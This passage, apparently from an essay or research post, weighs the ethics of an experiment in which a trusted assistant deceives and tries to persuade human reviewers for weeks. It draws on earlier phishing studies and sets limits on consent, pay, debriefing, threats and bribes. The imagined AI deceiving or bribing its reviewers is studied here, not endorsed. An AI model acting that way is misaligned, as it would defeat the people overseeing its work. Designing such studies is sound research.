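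The phishing exercises avoided it by not asking employees for individual consent. The researchers justified this partly on the grounds that the companies already ran such exercises and the added risk was small. Even so, Lain and colleagues' partner company cancelled one email, a fake message from the chief executive, because of the confusion it caused. Weeks of deception by a trusted assistant would be much more intrusive. If the reviewers were the company's own staff, they might also feel unable to refuse, so their managers shouldn't see individual results. Ho and colleagues' partner organisation promised its employees that their performance wouldn't affect their jobs.

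Reviewers should be able to leave at any time with fair pay, so the most they could lose is part of a bonus. The researchers would have to explain the deception promptly afterwards, and forbid threats, blackmail and the use of private information. Small, prearranged bribes might be acceptable if reviewers consented to them, but an offer large enough to change someone's life would not be. The experiment could measure how well professionals resist argument and deception with a few hundred pounds at stake, but not how they would respond to serious coercion.
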